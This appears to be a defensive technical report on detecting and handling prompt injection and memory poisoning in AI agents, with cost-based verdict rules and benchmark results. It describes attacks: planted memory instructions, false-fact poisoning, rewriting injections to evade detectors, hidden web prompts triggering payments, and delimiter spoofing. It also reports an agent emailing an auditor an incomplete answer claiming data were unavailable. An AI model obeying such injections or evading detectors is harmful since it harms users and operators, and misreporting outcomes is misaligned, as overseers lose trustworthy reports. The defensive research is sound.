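Detectors can watch what the agent does instead of judging words, but harmless and harmful behaviour can look as similar as harmless and harmful text. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, studied attacks that plant a false instruction in an agent's memory, such as one to send certain reports to an outside address. If the agent can find the address only in its memory, it must read that memory before it sends the email. Leong built a detector that looks for this sequence.

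The detector separated successful attacks from failed ones well. But in tests on 13 models, it flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions, because agents doing legitimate work also look up an address before they write to someone. Leong calculates that if 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of the flagged sessions would be attacks.

Checking the recipient can flag many harmless emails, because stolen data has to go to an outside address and much ordinary business email does too. Leong's recipient check flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside business contacts, and a check that combined the sequence and the recipient still flagged 45% of them, or about 58. A rule that flags every invoice with a new bank account would have the same problem, since honest suppliers change banks too.

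### Why most flags are wrong when poisoned files are rare

Suppose a detector has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 2.15%, and a company receives 10,000 files, of which 100 are poisoned. The detector catches 90 of the 100 and misses 10. It also flags 2.15% of the 9,900 harmless files, which is about 213. Of 303 flags in total, 90 are right, so precision is about 30%. In general:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

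| Poisoned files in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | Harmless files flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 213 | 30% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 215 | 4% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 215 | 0.4% |

The last row gives averages over many batches of 10,000 files. The number of real attacks changes from row to row, but the number of false alarms stays nearly the same because almost all the files are harmless in every case.

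The 2.15% false positive rate is the Kev gate's result on pages chosen to be difficult, and the 90% recall is an assumption. With 100 poisoned files, about 53% of flags would be right at a false positive rate of 0.8%, but only about 14% at 5.4%, and both rates are within the gate's interval. Shire and Kim made the same calculation for their best detector, using its much lower error rate on ordinary text. They found that 89% of flags would be right if one input in ten were an attack, 43% at one in 100, and 7% at one in 1,000.

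The first row corresponds to the résumé study, where about 1% of résumés had hidden text of any kind. Only about one résumé in 1,400 had hidden instructions, so if a detector with these error rates looked only for those, about 3% of its flags would be right.

If one file in 10,000 is poisoned, a detector can wrongly flag only about one harmless file in 11,000 (0.009%) for half its flags to be right. To show with 95% confidence that a detector meets that rate, testers would need to run it on about 33,000 harmless files without a false alarm. Published tests are much smaller. Three of the detectors in Karunanidhi's table flagged none of the 750 ordinary texts, which rules out only false positive rates above about 0.4%.

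A flag can be useful even if it is usually wrong. At the assumed rates, the detector is about 42 times as likely to flag a poisoned file as a harmless one. A flag raises the chance that a file is poisoned from 0.01% to 0.4% where poisoned files are rarest, and from 1% to 30% where they are most common. In either case, how much to restrict an agent depends on what the agent can do.

### Injections that detectors miss

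Some detectors stop catching attacks when operators tune them to avoid false alarms. Hashmi and colleagues adjusted five published detectors until each flagged less than 4% of the harmless texts in NotInject. None of the five then caught any of NVIDIA's attacks, which hide instructions in tool results to make an agent take an unauthorised action. The researchers' own detector, in its best version for strict use, caught 2.3%. GPT-4.1 mini, a general-purpose model, caught 75% while flagging 1.5% of NotInject. The small detectors probably missed NVIDIA's attacks because they had learned the wording of other attack collections.

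Detectors also do worse on attacks that appear after their training. Hashmi and colleagues trained a model to predict which emails would get past an email assistant's defences, using data from a two-phase Microsoft contest in which people tried to take over the assistant. The model's F1 score was 0.82 when they mixed the phases and tested on a random sample, but only 0.46 when they trained it on the first phase and tested it on the second. A company that installs a detector is in the second situation, because it will face attacks that do not exist yet. Many published results come from random samples, so they are likely to be too optimistic.

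Attackers who can study a detector often get past it, as Munirathinam found with two of the detectors in prompt-shield. In the email study, padding an attack with words that the detector associates with safe mail reduced recall.

An injection that gets past the detector must still get the model to obey it. Ghadamyari and Habibi had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the instructions on 200 pages up to eight times each, showing it Kev's score and the model's answer after every attempt. All 200 pages ended up with scores below 0.35, low enough to pass. But only 3.5% of the rewritten instructions worked with the gate and mitigations on, compared with 6.5% of the originals. Making the instructions look less like orders to an AI also made the model less likely to follow them. This is encouraging, but the answering model was small, and a more capable one might act on a subtler hint. The researchers also did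 not test an attacker with more attempts, a stronger rewriting model, or access to Kev's internal weights.

### False statements with no instruction

A false statement, like the invoice's new account number, can mislead an agent without containing any instruction for a detector to find. Karunanidhi measured how much damage such statements do in an agent's memory.

The test used LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about facts buried in long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a language model invented a wrong answer and wrote three short, ordinary-looking exchanges that repeated it. In one case, the user had 20 playlists on a music service and the planted exchange gave the number as 15. The 360 false entries made up 1.2% of the memory and cut the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%.

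Aegis screened every entry before saving it and refused none of the 360. The same kind of screening, with a language model included, had caught 83.2% of the attacks in tool results, so a weak detector alone doesn't explain this result. A false entry about playlists has the same form as a true one, so the screening would need the correct number to tell them apart. Karunanidhi argues that this limit applies to any detector that examines only the text. A check that also had access to older records could detect that two entries disagree, but it would still need a basis for favoring one.

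Some misleading text has a recognisable style. In a separate experiment, Ghadamyari and Habibi mixed real web passages with clickbait written by a language model and used Kev to judge whether each text was filler or designed to mislead. Kev gave 96% of the clickbait a score above 0.7, but only 1.2% of the real passages. When two-thirds of the available pages were clickbait, the share of correct answers fell from 84% to 28% without a filter. With Kev screening all the candidate pages before the search program chose the best ten, the share was 83%. When Kev screened only the ten pages the search program had already chosen, an average of less than one page per question remained, and the share was 23%. Kev can filter out clickbait because of its style, but the planted exchanges in Karunanidhi's test read like normal conversation.

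If the text gives nothing away, the source might. Aegis ranks stored entries by adding up several weighted terms, including similarity to the question and trust in the source. The trust values are 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted sources such as web pages. Other things being equal, an untrusted entry outranks a trusted one if its similarity score is higher by more than

(trust weight × 0.7) / similarity weight

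With the default weights of 0.15 and 0.60, this margin is 0.175. The false entries repeated the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32, well above the margin. Accuracy with these weights was 31.7%, and the difference from having no defence could easily be due to chance.

Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45, which widened the margin to 0.544. Accuracy rose to 47.5%, but the new margin was so wide that practically no untrusted entry, true or false, could outrank a trusted one. Another version of the test had no false entries, and the correct answers came from untrusted sources. In that version, the wider margin cut accuracy from 85.8% to 4.2%, and the model declined to answer in nearly all cases.

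That last result is also a kind of false positive, since the ranking treats every untrusted entry as if it were poisoned. Karunanidhi concludes that no setting of the trust weight would both resist a capable attacker and keep harmless material from untrusted sources. Karunanidhi instead proposes limiting how much of the retrieved text may come from such sources, but has not yet built or tested such a limit.

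## Choosing a verdict from risk, cost and the receiving agent's powers

A safety layer rarely knows whether a document is poisoned, but it still has to choose a verdict. One method is to estimate the average cost of each verdict and choose the one with the lowest. This requires the probability that the document is poisoned, and the cost of each verdict if the document is poisoned and if it is clean. Those costs depend on what the receiving agent can do, so the best verdict for a document can differ between handoffs.

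### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that the document is poisoned. If verdict v costs L(v) on a poisoned document and U(v) on a clean one, its expected cost is

C(v) = p × L(v) + (1 − p) × U(v)

The layer picks the verdict with the lowest C(v). L(v) is itself an average, because an agent does not follow every injection it reads. If a false invoice would cost the company 10,000 and the agent would pay one in ten, L(allow) is 1,000. U(v) covers delay, staff time and work the agent can't do.

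The table gives invented costs for the supplier's invoice just before it reaches the payments agent. Only the ratios between them affect the verdict.

| Verdict | Cost if poisoned (L) | Cost if clean (U) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1,000 | 0 | The agent may pay the attacker; an honest supplier gets its money on time |
| Read-only | 60 | 5 | The agent can't pay but may pass on false details; a person has to make the payment |
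| Quarantine | 10 | 12 | The check costs time and sometimes releases a bad file; an honest supplier waits |
| Block | 2 | 40 | Little can go wrong; an honest supplier goes unpaid and has to complain |

The expected cost of each verdict is a straight line when plotted against p. The verdict changes where two lines cross. For allow and read-only, the crossing is at

1000p = 60p + 5(1 − p)

This simplifies to 945p = 5, so p is about 0.5%. Read-only costs 5 + 55p and quarantine costs 12 − 2p, so the two are equal when p is about 12%. Block costs 40 − 38p, which falls below the cost of quarantine when p rises above about 78%.

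For any verdict v and a stricter verdict w, the threshold is

p* = (U(w) − U(v)) / [(U(w) − U(v)) + (L(v) − L(w))]

The numerator is the extra burden of applying the stricter verdict to a clean document. The term L(v) − L(w) is the harm that the stricter verdict prevents when the document is poisoned. The more harm it prevents, the less suspicion is needed to justify it.

| Chance that the invoice is poisoned | Allow | Read-only | Quarantine | Block | Cheapest |
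|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 40.0 | Allow |
| 5% | 50.0 | 7.8 | 11.9 | 38.1 | Read-only |
| 15% | 150.0 | 13.3 | 11.7 | 34.3 | Quarantine |
| 90% | 900.0 | 54.5 | 10.2 | 5.8 | Block |

Most wrong choices among the three stricter verdicts (read-only, quarantine and block) add little cost. At 15% risk, the cost of read-only is only 1.6 higher than that of quarantine. Wrongly allowing a file adds far more, so the layer's accuracy matters most when it classifies a file as safe.

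The verdict on a flagged file depends on the base rate as well as the flag, because both affect p. With the detector from the earlier example, a flagged invoice has a 30% chance of being poisoned if one file in 100 is poisoned, so the layer should quarantine it. If one in 1,000 is poisoned, the chance is 4%, and read-only has the lowest expected cost. If one in 10,000 is poisoned, the chance is 0.4%, and the layer should allow the invoice, because allowing it has an expected cost of 4, against about 5.2 for read-only.

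### The same file before a different agent

Now the file goes to an agent that writes summaries for one employee and has no tools that change, send or run anything. It can mislead its reader but can't move money, so allow now costs 60 on a poisoned file and still 0 on a clean one. Read-only mode would remove none of this agent's powers, so the choice is among allow, quarantine and block. Allow and quarantine have the same expected cost when the probability p that the file is poisoned is about 19% (60p = 12 − 2p).

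The layer therefore quarantines a file with a 15% chance of being poisoned if it is going to the payments agent, but allows the same file if it is going to the summariser. For the summariser, the expected loss is 9 from allowing the file and 11.7 from quarantining it.

The 60 for allowing a poisoned file has to include any losses the summary causes later. Suppose the payments agent also reads the summaries, and one poisoned summary in ten leads to the loss of 1,000. That adds 100 to the cost of allowing a poisoned file, and the threshold falls from 19% to about 7%. The file at 15% would then go into quarantine at both handoffs. A company that looks only at the summariser's own tools would miss this added cost, as well as leaks like EchoLeak, which needed no action tool.

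### Chow's reject option and three-way spam filtering

The rule comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, considered characters distorted by wear or electrical noise and let the machine reject a character instead of naming it. Chow assigned a weight to each kind of error, to rejection and to correct recognition, then derived the system with the lowest expected loss. In a variant, the operator fixes the share of characters rejected, and the system makes as few errors as possible at that share. A company with a limited number of reviewers faces a similar problem.

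Researchers now call this refusal a reject option. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) dates research on this option to 1970, when Chow and Martin Hellman each published on it, but the 1957 paper already assigns a penalty to refusing.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for two classes. A wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs 0, and a refusal costs c. If p is the probability that a document is poisoned, calling it clean has an expected cost of p, and calling it poisoned has an expected cost of 1 − p. When c is below 0.5, refusing has the lowest expected cost for any p between c and 1 − c. With c at 0.2, the system refuses when p is between 20% and 80%. This is the cost rule with three verdicts, whose costs for a poisoned and a clean document are (1, 0) for allow, (c, c) for quarantine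 and (0, 1) for block. The system doesn't need an exact p, since it would block the document at either 88% or 96%.

*A Three-Way Decision Approach to Email Spam Filtering* (Zhou, Yao and Luo, 2010) applies the same reasoning to email. Its filter accepts a message, rejects it, or leaves it undecided until someone has collected more information. It calculates two thresholds from the cost of each action. The reading list *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)* describes such thresholds as the level of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection that a user will tolerate. A later version of the filter, in *Cost-sensitive three-way email spam filtering* (Zhou, Yao and Luo, 2014), puts undecided messages in a "suspected" folder for the user to examine. In the paper's experiments, the filter mistook fewer legitimate emails for spam.

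A spam filter does most harm when it hides a legitimate message, but the payments agent does most harm when it acts on a poisoned file, so it should allow a file only if the risk of poisoning is very low. Quarantine postpones the decision, as the suspected folder does. Neither of these methods has an equivalent of read-only, which hands over the document at once but limits the damage if it turns out to be poisoned.

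### DASGuard: permission first, risk score second

*From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (Tan, Dou et al., 2026) presents DASGuard, a policy for agents that uses a risk score only after checking permissions. It is designed to stop attacks that unfold over several steps. In one of the paper's examples, a project note calls for a short diagnostic block in every release report. A later settings file defines that block as text copied from a private file. When the user asks for the report, the agent puts private text into a shared document, although each step looks harmless.

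DASGuard acts later than a safety layer at the handoff. After the agent has read the document and proposed a tool call or file change, DASGuard examines the proposal before it takes effect. It searches for passages that could control the agent's later behaviour, records each as a finding and traces where it came from. It treats text from the user and the system as trusted, a workspace file as clean unless it overlaps an earlier finding, and everything else as untrusted.

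DASGuard then takes the first of these four cases that applies:

1. Block the finding if it reaches a protected surface and no trusted text authorises it. Protected surfaces are actions outside the workspace, system actions, and changes to the text that controls the agent.
2. Preserve it if trusted text authorises it.
3. Sanitise it if its risk score reaches a threshold and its source is not trusted.
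4. Preserve it otherwise.

Authorisation must match both the action and its target, and a user's prohibition overrides a permission. DASGuard sanitises a passage by deleting it, quoting it as data or marking it as unverified. It rejects the whole operation if even one finding is blocked.

The order determines how much the score matters. DASGuard blocks an unauthorised finding at a protected surface even if its risk score is low, and preserves an authorised one even if its score is high. Under the cost rule, the first case corresponds to a harm so great that p no longer matters. The third case resembles an ordinary threshold, but Tan and colleagues publish no value for it, so nobody can work out how it trades harm against lost work.

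Transferring money to the new account on the invoice would be an action outside the workspace. If DASGuard recorded the hidden line as a finding, it would block the transfer, because no trusted text names that account. But the line contains no command, so the detector may not record it, and then none of the four cases would apply.

Tan and colleagues tested DASGuard on 919 malicious steps from 339 simulated attacks on an agent running GPT-5.4. The attack success rate was 95.5% without a defence, 74.3% with the next best defence and 15.8% with DASGuard. DASGuard did worst on attacks that falsify a local document, which succeeded in 29% of steps.

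DASGuard wrongly flagged 12 of 92 clean steps (13.0%). The 95% Wilson interval for the true rate is about 8% to 21%, but the real uncertainty is wider because the 92 steps come from only 23 tasks. Some of those tasks were borderline cases, chosen because they look security-relevant. Tan and colleagues suggest sending such cases to the user. They have not yet tested DASGuard against attackers who know how it works.

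### Detector scores are not probabilities

The cost rule requires the probability that a document is poisoned, and a detector's score can serve as that probability only if the detector is calibrated. In a calibrated detector, about 20% of the documents scored at 20% are poisoned, and likewise at every other score. A detector can usually score attacks higher than harmless texts and still be poorly calibrated. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), several detectors separated attacks from harmless texts well overall but did poorly under a strict limit on false positives, which the paper attributes to poor calibration.

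In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors' scores can be used to choose between allowing an input, blocking it and sending it to a reviewer. They used 47,611 texts, 88% of them attacks. One detector, Jev, is a decision model that its maker trained to give calibrated probabilities, but these were on average 54 percentage points away from the true share of attacks. GPT-5.5, asked to state a probability, was off by 22 points.

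Lan and colleagues assigned illustrative costs: 1 for blocking a harmless text, 100 for missing an attack and 0.5 for a review. With correct probabilities and a perfect reviewer, the cost rule would allow texts with less than a 0.5% chance of being an attack, block those above 50% and send the rest for review. In practice, the system had to send about 92% of texts to the reviewer, GPT-5.5 at a very cautious setting, to bring missed attacks down to 1%. It still blocked between 41% and 46% of the harmless texts.

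This policy cost between 1.35 and 1.39 per text. Under the same cost assumptions, blocking every text unread would have cost 0.12, because only 12% of the texts were harmless. If one text in 1,000 were an attack, blocking everything would cost about 1.00 and allowing everything 0.10. So a company can't assume that a policy that does well in a test full of attacks will suit its own mix of texts, and a target such as "miss no more than 1%" may be far from the lowest-cost choice.

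An operator can adjust a calibrated score for a different base rate by converting it to odds. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 that the file is poisoned. If half the test files were poisoned but only one in 1,000 of the company's files is, the odds become 4 to 999, a probability of about 0.4%. This works only if the poisoned files the company receives resemble those in the test.

No such correction helps with attacks that a detector scores as almost certainly safe. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set three detectors to flag about 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, then tried them on other kinds of attack. The share of attacks they missed ranged from 1% to 97%. Whenever a detector missed enough attacks to measure, it gave the missed attacks an average score of about 1% or less. A high L(allow) offers little protection when the layer multiplies it by a p that is wrongly close to zero.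 If the layer takes a score of 0.1% for a poisoned invoice at face value, it calculates an expected loss of 1 from allowing the invoice, although allowing a poisoned invoice loses 1,000 on average.

An overall calibration figure can hide this failure. In one of Biswas's tests, Prompt Guard 2 had a calibration error of 0.06 across 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, but 0.91 on the attacks alone. The overall error was low because harmless documents outnumbered attacks by 13 to 1 and the detector rightly gave most of them scores near zero. Operators should ask for the figure on attacks alone.

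### Attackers choose which documents arrive

An attacker can test wordings against a detector and send the one that scores lowest, whereas nobody distorted printed characters to fool Chow's machine. Biswas had a program rewrite injections as innocuous prose without access to the detectors' internals, and the detectors' miss rate rose to nearly 100%. Some of the rewritten injections still worked on the target models, most often in the most dangerous category.

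The value of p for a given score can therefore change after the company installs the detector. If past files with a score of 0.1% were almost all clean, attackers have a reason to produce files with that score. The layer will then underestimate p at the scores where it allows files.

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a system to refuse to answer. One is ambiguity, when the evidence fits more than one answer. The other is novelty, when the input is unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because someone built it to mislead the system. Thresholds on p deal with ambiguity, but novelty needs a separate check, which could quarantine a file with an unfamiliar structure whatever its score. That check wouldn't catch an injection rewritten to read like everyday business email.

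Older work on the reject option partly addresses the problem of unreliable probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method that sets two thresholds from a detector's measured error rates, without treating its scores as probabilities. One version also caps the share of cases the system may leave undecided. Both approaches assume that future documents resemble the ones used to set the thresholds, so they don't solve the problem of an attacker who adapts.

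### When harm is hard to price

The loss from a false payment is a definite amount, unlike the loss from a leaked contract or a false entry in an agent's memory. A rough estimate can still be enough for the cost rule, which only has to identify the cheapest verdict. For an invoice with a 5% chance of being poisoned, read-only costs 7.75. That is cheaper than allow whenever L(allow) is above 155, so the company doesn't need to work out whether the loss would be 500 or 50,000.

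The estimate of the loss matters much more when p is small. At p = 0.1%, read-only is better than allow only if the loss exceeds about 5,000. Most documents are probably in this range, so a company that can't estimate the loss within a factor of ten can't decide whether to allow most of its invoices. An average also understates a loss that the company could not survive. For such a loss, the company should set a hard limit on what the agent may spend instead of entering a larger number in the formula.

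The rule also judges each document separately, which is fine as long as the harms add up. But an attacker can split an instruction among several files that each look harmless, as in the DASGuard example. *RATION* (2026) describes a system that keeps a running total of risk during a task. A language model sorts the user's request into a category of similar tasks and extracts any limits the user stated. An ordinary program then checks every tool call against those limits and the usual behaviour for that category. It can block a call outright or step in when the accumulated risk passes a threshold.

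### Fixed rules by source and permission

The alternative to scoring is a fixed rule based on where a document came from and what the agent can do. Rewording an injection doesn't change either fact. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes a strict version, in which an agent that has read anything untrusted is treated as contaminated, along with everything it writes afterwards. Contaminated content may not drive high-risk actions, such as running commands, sending email, changing permissions or saving material for other agents. The paper argues that no general method can determine whether a text has influenced a model's later decisions, so the defence assumes that it has.

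DASGuard's results give some support to this approach. When Tan and colleagues removed the source labels, the attack success rate rose from 15.8% to 92.7%, while removing the record of earlier findings raised it only to 20.1%. But the labels feed both the permission checks and the risk score, so the experiment shows that knowing the source matters, not that fixed rules work better than scores.

Combining several signals into one score can also weaken a clear sign of danger. *CARE* (2026) describes a checker for the commands an agent wants to run. It adds up four signals, three with a weight of 0.30 and one with 0.10. By default, it allows a command that scores below 0.15, warns up to 0.35 and denies anything higher. A perfect match with a known dangerous pattern contributes only 0.30, so unless another signal adds to the score, the command gets a warning instead of a denial. *ClawSentry*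 (2026) avoids this by applying fixed rules before it calculates any combined score. If a high-danger tool is about to act on a password or a system file, the verdict is immediately "critical".

A fixed rule also implies a cost for errors without stating it. Under the strict rule from *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, the payments agent could not pay any invoice by itself, because every invoice comes from outside the company, so all invoices would in effect be read-only. With the invented costs and a 0.1% chance that an invoice is poisoned, this costs about 5 per invoice, compared with 1 if the layer allows them all, a difference of about 40,000 over 10,000 invoices. A company that adopts the rule is acting as if the average loss from a poisoned invoice were above 5,000 instead of 1,000. That may be right, but someone should check. A rule can also have larger drawbacks than it appears to, as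 Karunanidhi's test of a heavy preference for trusted sources showed.

A threshold chosen by hand also implies a judgment about how much worse it is to run a harmful command than to issue a warning. CARE's scores are weighted sums, not probabilities, so the ratio implied by its default threshold of 0.15 is unknown. If the scores were probabilities, and a warning were equally bad whether or not the command was harmful, the threshold would imply that running a harmful command is less than seven times as bad as a warning. Few companies would accept that ratio for a command that deletes their files.

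The two approaches work best together. A company can use the cost rule in advance to set a default verdict for each source and each agent, based on how often that source has sent poisoned files. A high detector score can then make the verdict stricter, but a low score should not loosen it for an agent that can do serious damage, since detectors give low scores to the attacks they miss. This causes more false alarms and more work for reviewers than letting the score move the verdict in either direction.

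Changing the agent's powers can achieve more than adjusting a threshold. Suppose the payments agent may pay only accounts already on file, and a clerk confirms any change by phoning the supplier on a known number. Allowing a poisoned invoice might then cost 60 instead of 1,000, while the occasional phone call might add an average of 0.2 to the cost of each clean invoice. At a 0.1% chance of poisoning, the average cost of allowing an invoice falls from 1 to about 0.26. Allow has the lowest average cost of the verdicts until the chance of poisoning reaches about 19%. If a detector wrongly scores the supplier's PDF as safe, the expected loss is 60.

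## Allowing and blocking: the two final verdicts

An allow verdict is hard to undo, because the agent can act on the text as soon as it reads it. A block leaves the agent to finish its task without the document. Both verdicts can fail in ways that depend more on the agent receiving the file or error message than on the detector.

### What the agent receives under allow

When the layer allows an artifact, the software that runs the agent adds the text to the model's context, and all the agent's tools remain available. The software can add the text as is or mark it as untrusted. Common ways to mark it are a warning in the agent's standing instructions, a reminder after the text, and delimiters that show where the untrusted text begins and ends. These methods make the model more likely to treat the text as data rather than as instructions, but they don't restrict what the agent can do.

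*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib et al., 2026) compared these methods on agents that maintain computer networks. In each scenario, a model receives a legitimate task and an artifact, such as a trouble ticket or a log, and proposes one tool call. Weak attacks openly tell the model to break the rules. Strong attacks imitate normal business, for example by claiming that a manager has already approved a change. An action counts as unsafe if it changes the network without real approval or exposes a confidential map of it. The researchers ran 80 attack scenarios once on each of three small open models, 240 cases in total, and no attacker adapted to the defences.

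| Defence | Unsafe actions, weak attacks | Unsafe actions, strong attacks | Unsafe actions, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% | 82.5% |
| Warning | 13.4% | 37.8% | 25.6% |
| Warning and reminder | 10.8% | 32.5% | 21.7% |
| Delimiters | 8.3% | 28.3% | 18.3% |
| Two-pass judge | 5.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% |

The two-pass judge is a second call to the same model. It receives the user's task and the proposed action but not the artifact, so the injected text has little chance to influence it. It still allowed unsafe actions in 24 of the 240 cases because it had no record of which changes the company had approved. The 95% intervals for the three marking methods overlap, so the methods' order in the table is uncertain. Under every defence in the table, strong attacks succeeded about three times as often as weak ones.

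The averages also cover large differences between models. With delimiters, Qwen2.5-7B took an unsafe action in 39 of its 80 cases, Mistral-7B in 4 and Llama 3.1 8B in 1. An operator who tested delimiters only on the Llama model would think they prevent almost all unsafe actions.

Shayoni and colleagues also tested two controls on the action instead of the text. Switching off the tool that changes the network cut unsafe actions to 5%, but it also blocked all 30 approved changes and did nothing to stop the 12 attacks on the network map. The other was an ordinary program that checked each proposed change against the company's approval record and restricted access to the map. It stopped every unsafe action and let all 30 approved changes through. This result was almost guaranteed because none of the attacks had a matching approval, and it holds only while attackers can't alter the record. The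 approval check is similar to the rule that the payments agent may pay only accounts already on file.

Delimiters work less well for messages between agents. Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) tested them in *MAS-Guard* on fixed sets of attacks against three recent models. With GPT-5.6 Terra, delimiters cut the attack success rate from 27.1% to 9.0%. About two-thirds of that drop came from one test, in which a retrieved page contains a decoy puzzle that makes the model waste effort. In a test where injected instructions spread from agent to agent, the rate fell only from 24.0% to 22.1%. It didn't fall at all in a test of private data leaking between agents.

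Delimiters also lowered scores on harmless tasks, from 50.0% to 45.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 50.7% to 38.7% for Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta. If the delimiters are fixed, an attacker who knows the closing marker can copy it into a document and make the text after it look trusted. Using a new random marker for each artifact prevents this.

### How well the reading model resists

Marking removes none of the agent's powers, so the risk of allowing an injection depends mainly on whether the model obeys it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, tests this with the fake software manual mentioned earlier, in which hidden text presents a $3 licence key as the fix for an error. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay with no spending limit, and tried it with 26 models in a sandbox without real money. Four models paid: Llama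 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler doesn't state how many times it ran each model, so one of the other 22 might pay on another try.

It is unclear whether any real agent has paid. The OECD's incident entry *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (July 3, 2026) mentions financial losses. But Zscaler found only that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received larger sums than the amount requested on the page, perhaps from earlier scams. Amit Banker, Zscaler's research director, told SC Media he suspects the attackers kept the price low to stay within agents' spending limits. A limit on each payment would cap the loss but not prevent it.

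Zscaler's second test suggests that a model's resistance also depends on what else it has read. The models had to judge whether a fake copy of a cryptocurrency site was genuine. None accepted the fake when they also had the real site's content. Without that content, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it also saw other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it saw only the fake. A payments agent that receives the account number on file with the invoice can make a similar comparison.

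Developers publish more systematic figures in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. An attack success rate in these reports means little without the attack budget, the number of attempts the attacker gets. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and two VentureBeat articles. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and the security firm Gray Swan tests models for it.

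| Model | Test | Success in one attempt | Success in repeated attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10; 63% within 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, safeguards off | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark | About 0.1% | 5–6% within 100, adapting to the model | Anthropic |
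| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker, safeguards off | 7.03% | – | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Newer injection benchmark | – | 16.5% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Newer injection benchmark | – | 20.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |

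According to TechFeed, the newer benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and government institutes in Britain and the United States because Claude models had scored almost perfectly on the older one. The low rates for Opus 4.7 come from the older benchmark, so they don't show that Opus 4.7 resists injections better than Opus 4.8. The comparison with Meta's and OpenAI's models comes from Anthropic's own system card.

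The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but in a graphical interface, even with safeguards on, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time. In the coding test of Opus 4.8, safeguards cut the single-attempt success rate from 7.03% to 2.09%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The true rate could still be up to about 3% of such scenarios, and a count of scenarios can't be compared with a count of attempts.

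Someone attacking a company by email can make 15 attempts for almost nothing. But newer models have improved enough to affect verdicts. If a model obeys one poisoned invoice in 500 instead of one in ten, the average cost of allowing one falls from 1,000 to 20 in the earlier example. Replacing that model with a cheaper one could raise that cost again, so the company should review its verdicts whenever it changes models.

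This reasoning applies only to injections that a model has to obey, so it doesn't cover the false account number in the supplier's invoice.

An attack can also succeed because the request appears to come from someone the model trusts. In an exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving a prompt to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt included routine steps but also asked the agent to send a file of access keys to an outside address, which it did in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. A payments agent might trust a request from the purchasing agent in the same way.

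### What the agent does after a block

If the verdict is block, the layer refuses the file and returns an error to the agent. The agent may then stop, make a new plan or look for a substitute.

Kachuee and colleagues describe several such runs. In one, a guard blocked a harmless web search, and the agent returned no answer. In another, a user asked a group of agents to email a list of departments to an auditor. A guard blocked the internal message containing the list, and the last agent emailed the auditor anyway, saying that the data were unavailable. Blocking worked in a third run, in which a compromised agent kept inserting a person's name into code. The researchers' own system, MAS-Guard, blocked the agent's messages until the agent produced a clean version.

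The incomplete email is a warning for the invoice chain, where a payment run might appear to finish normally but leave out one supplier.

If the layer blocks a poisoned page, the agent could easily find another when it searches for a substitute. The attacker behind the fake manual filled its code with search terms so that it would rank highly, and Zscaler found ten code repositories that linked to similar sites.

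The error message should therefore name a permitted next step. It should also identify the file and give a standard reason for the refusal, but never quote the file, because the quoted text could contain the injection. In NetInjectBench, the control that checked the approval record replaced each refused action with a safe one from a fixed list, such as reading the logs or opening a ticket. For the invoice, the next step could be to ask a clerk to call the supplier on a known number.

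### When to block

A block is easiest to justify when the file is already known to be bad. If its hash matches that of a file someone has confirmed as poisoned, the layer doesn't need to check it any further.

Blocking also makes sense when a file contains active content that nobody needs. The layer could remove that content from a copy, but there is no legitimate reason for an invoice to start another program. Refusing the file and asking for a plain version causes an honest supplier little trouble.

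The layer should also block a file if it cannot safely extract what the task requires. Examples are an encrypted attachment that nobody at the company can open and a form that shows its contents only after running a script from an unknown sender.

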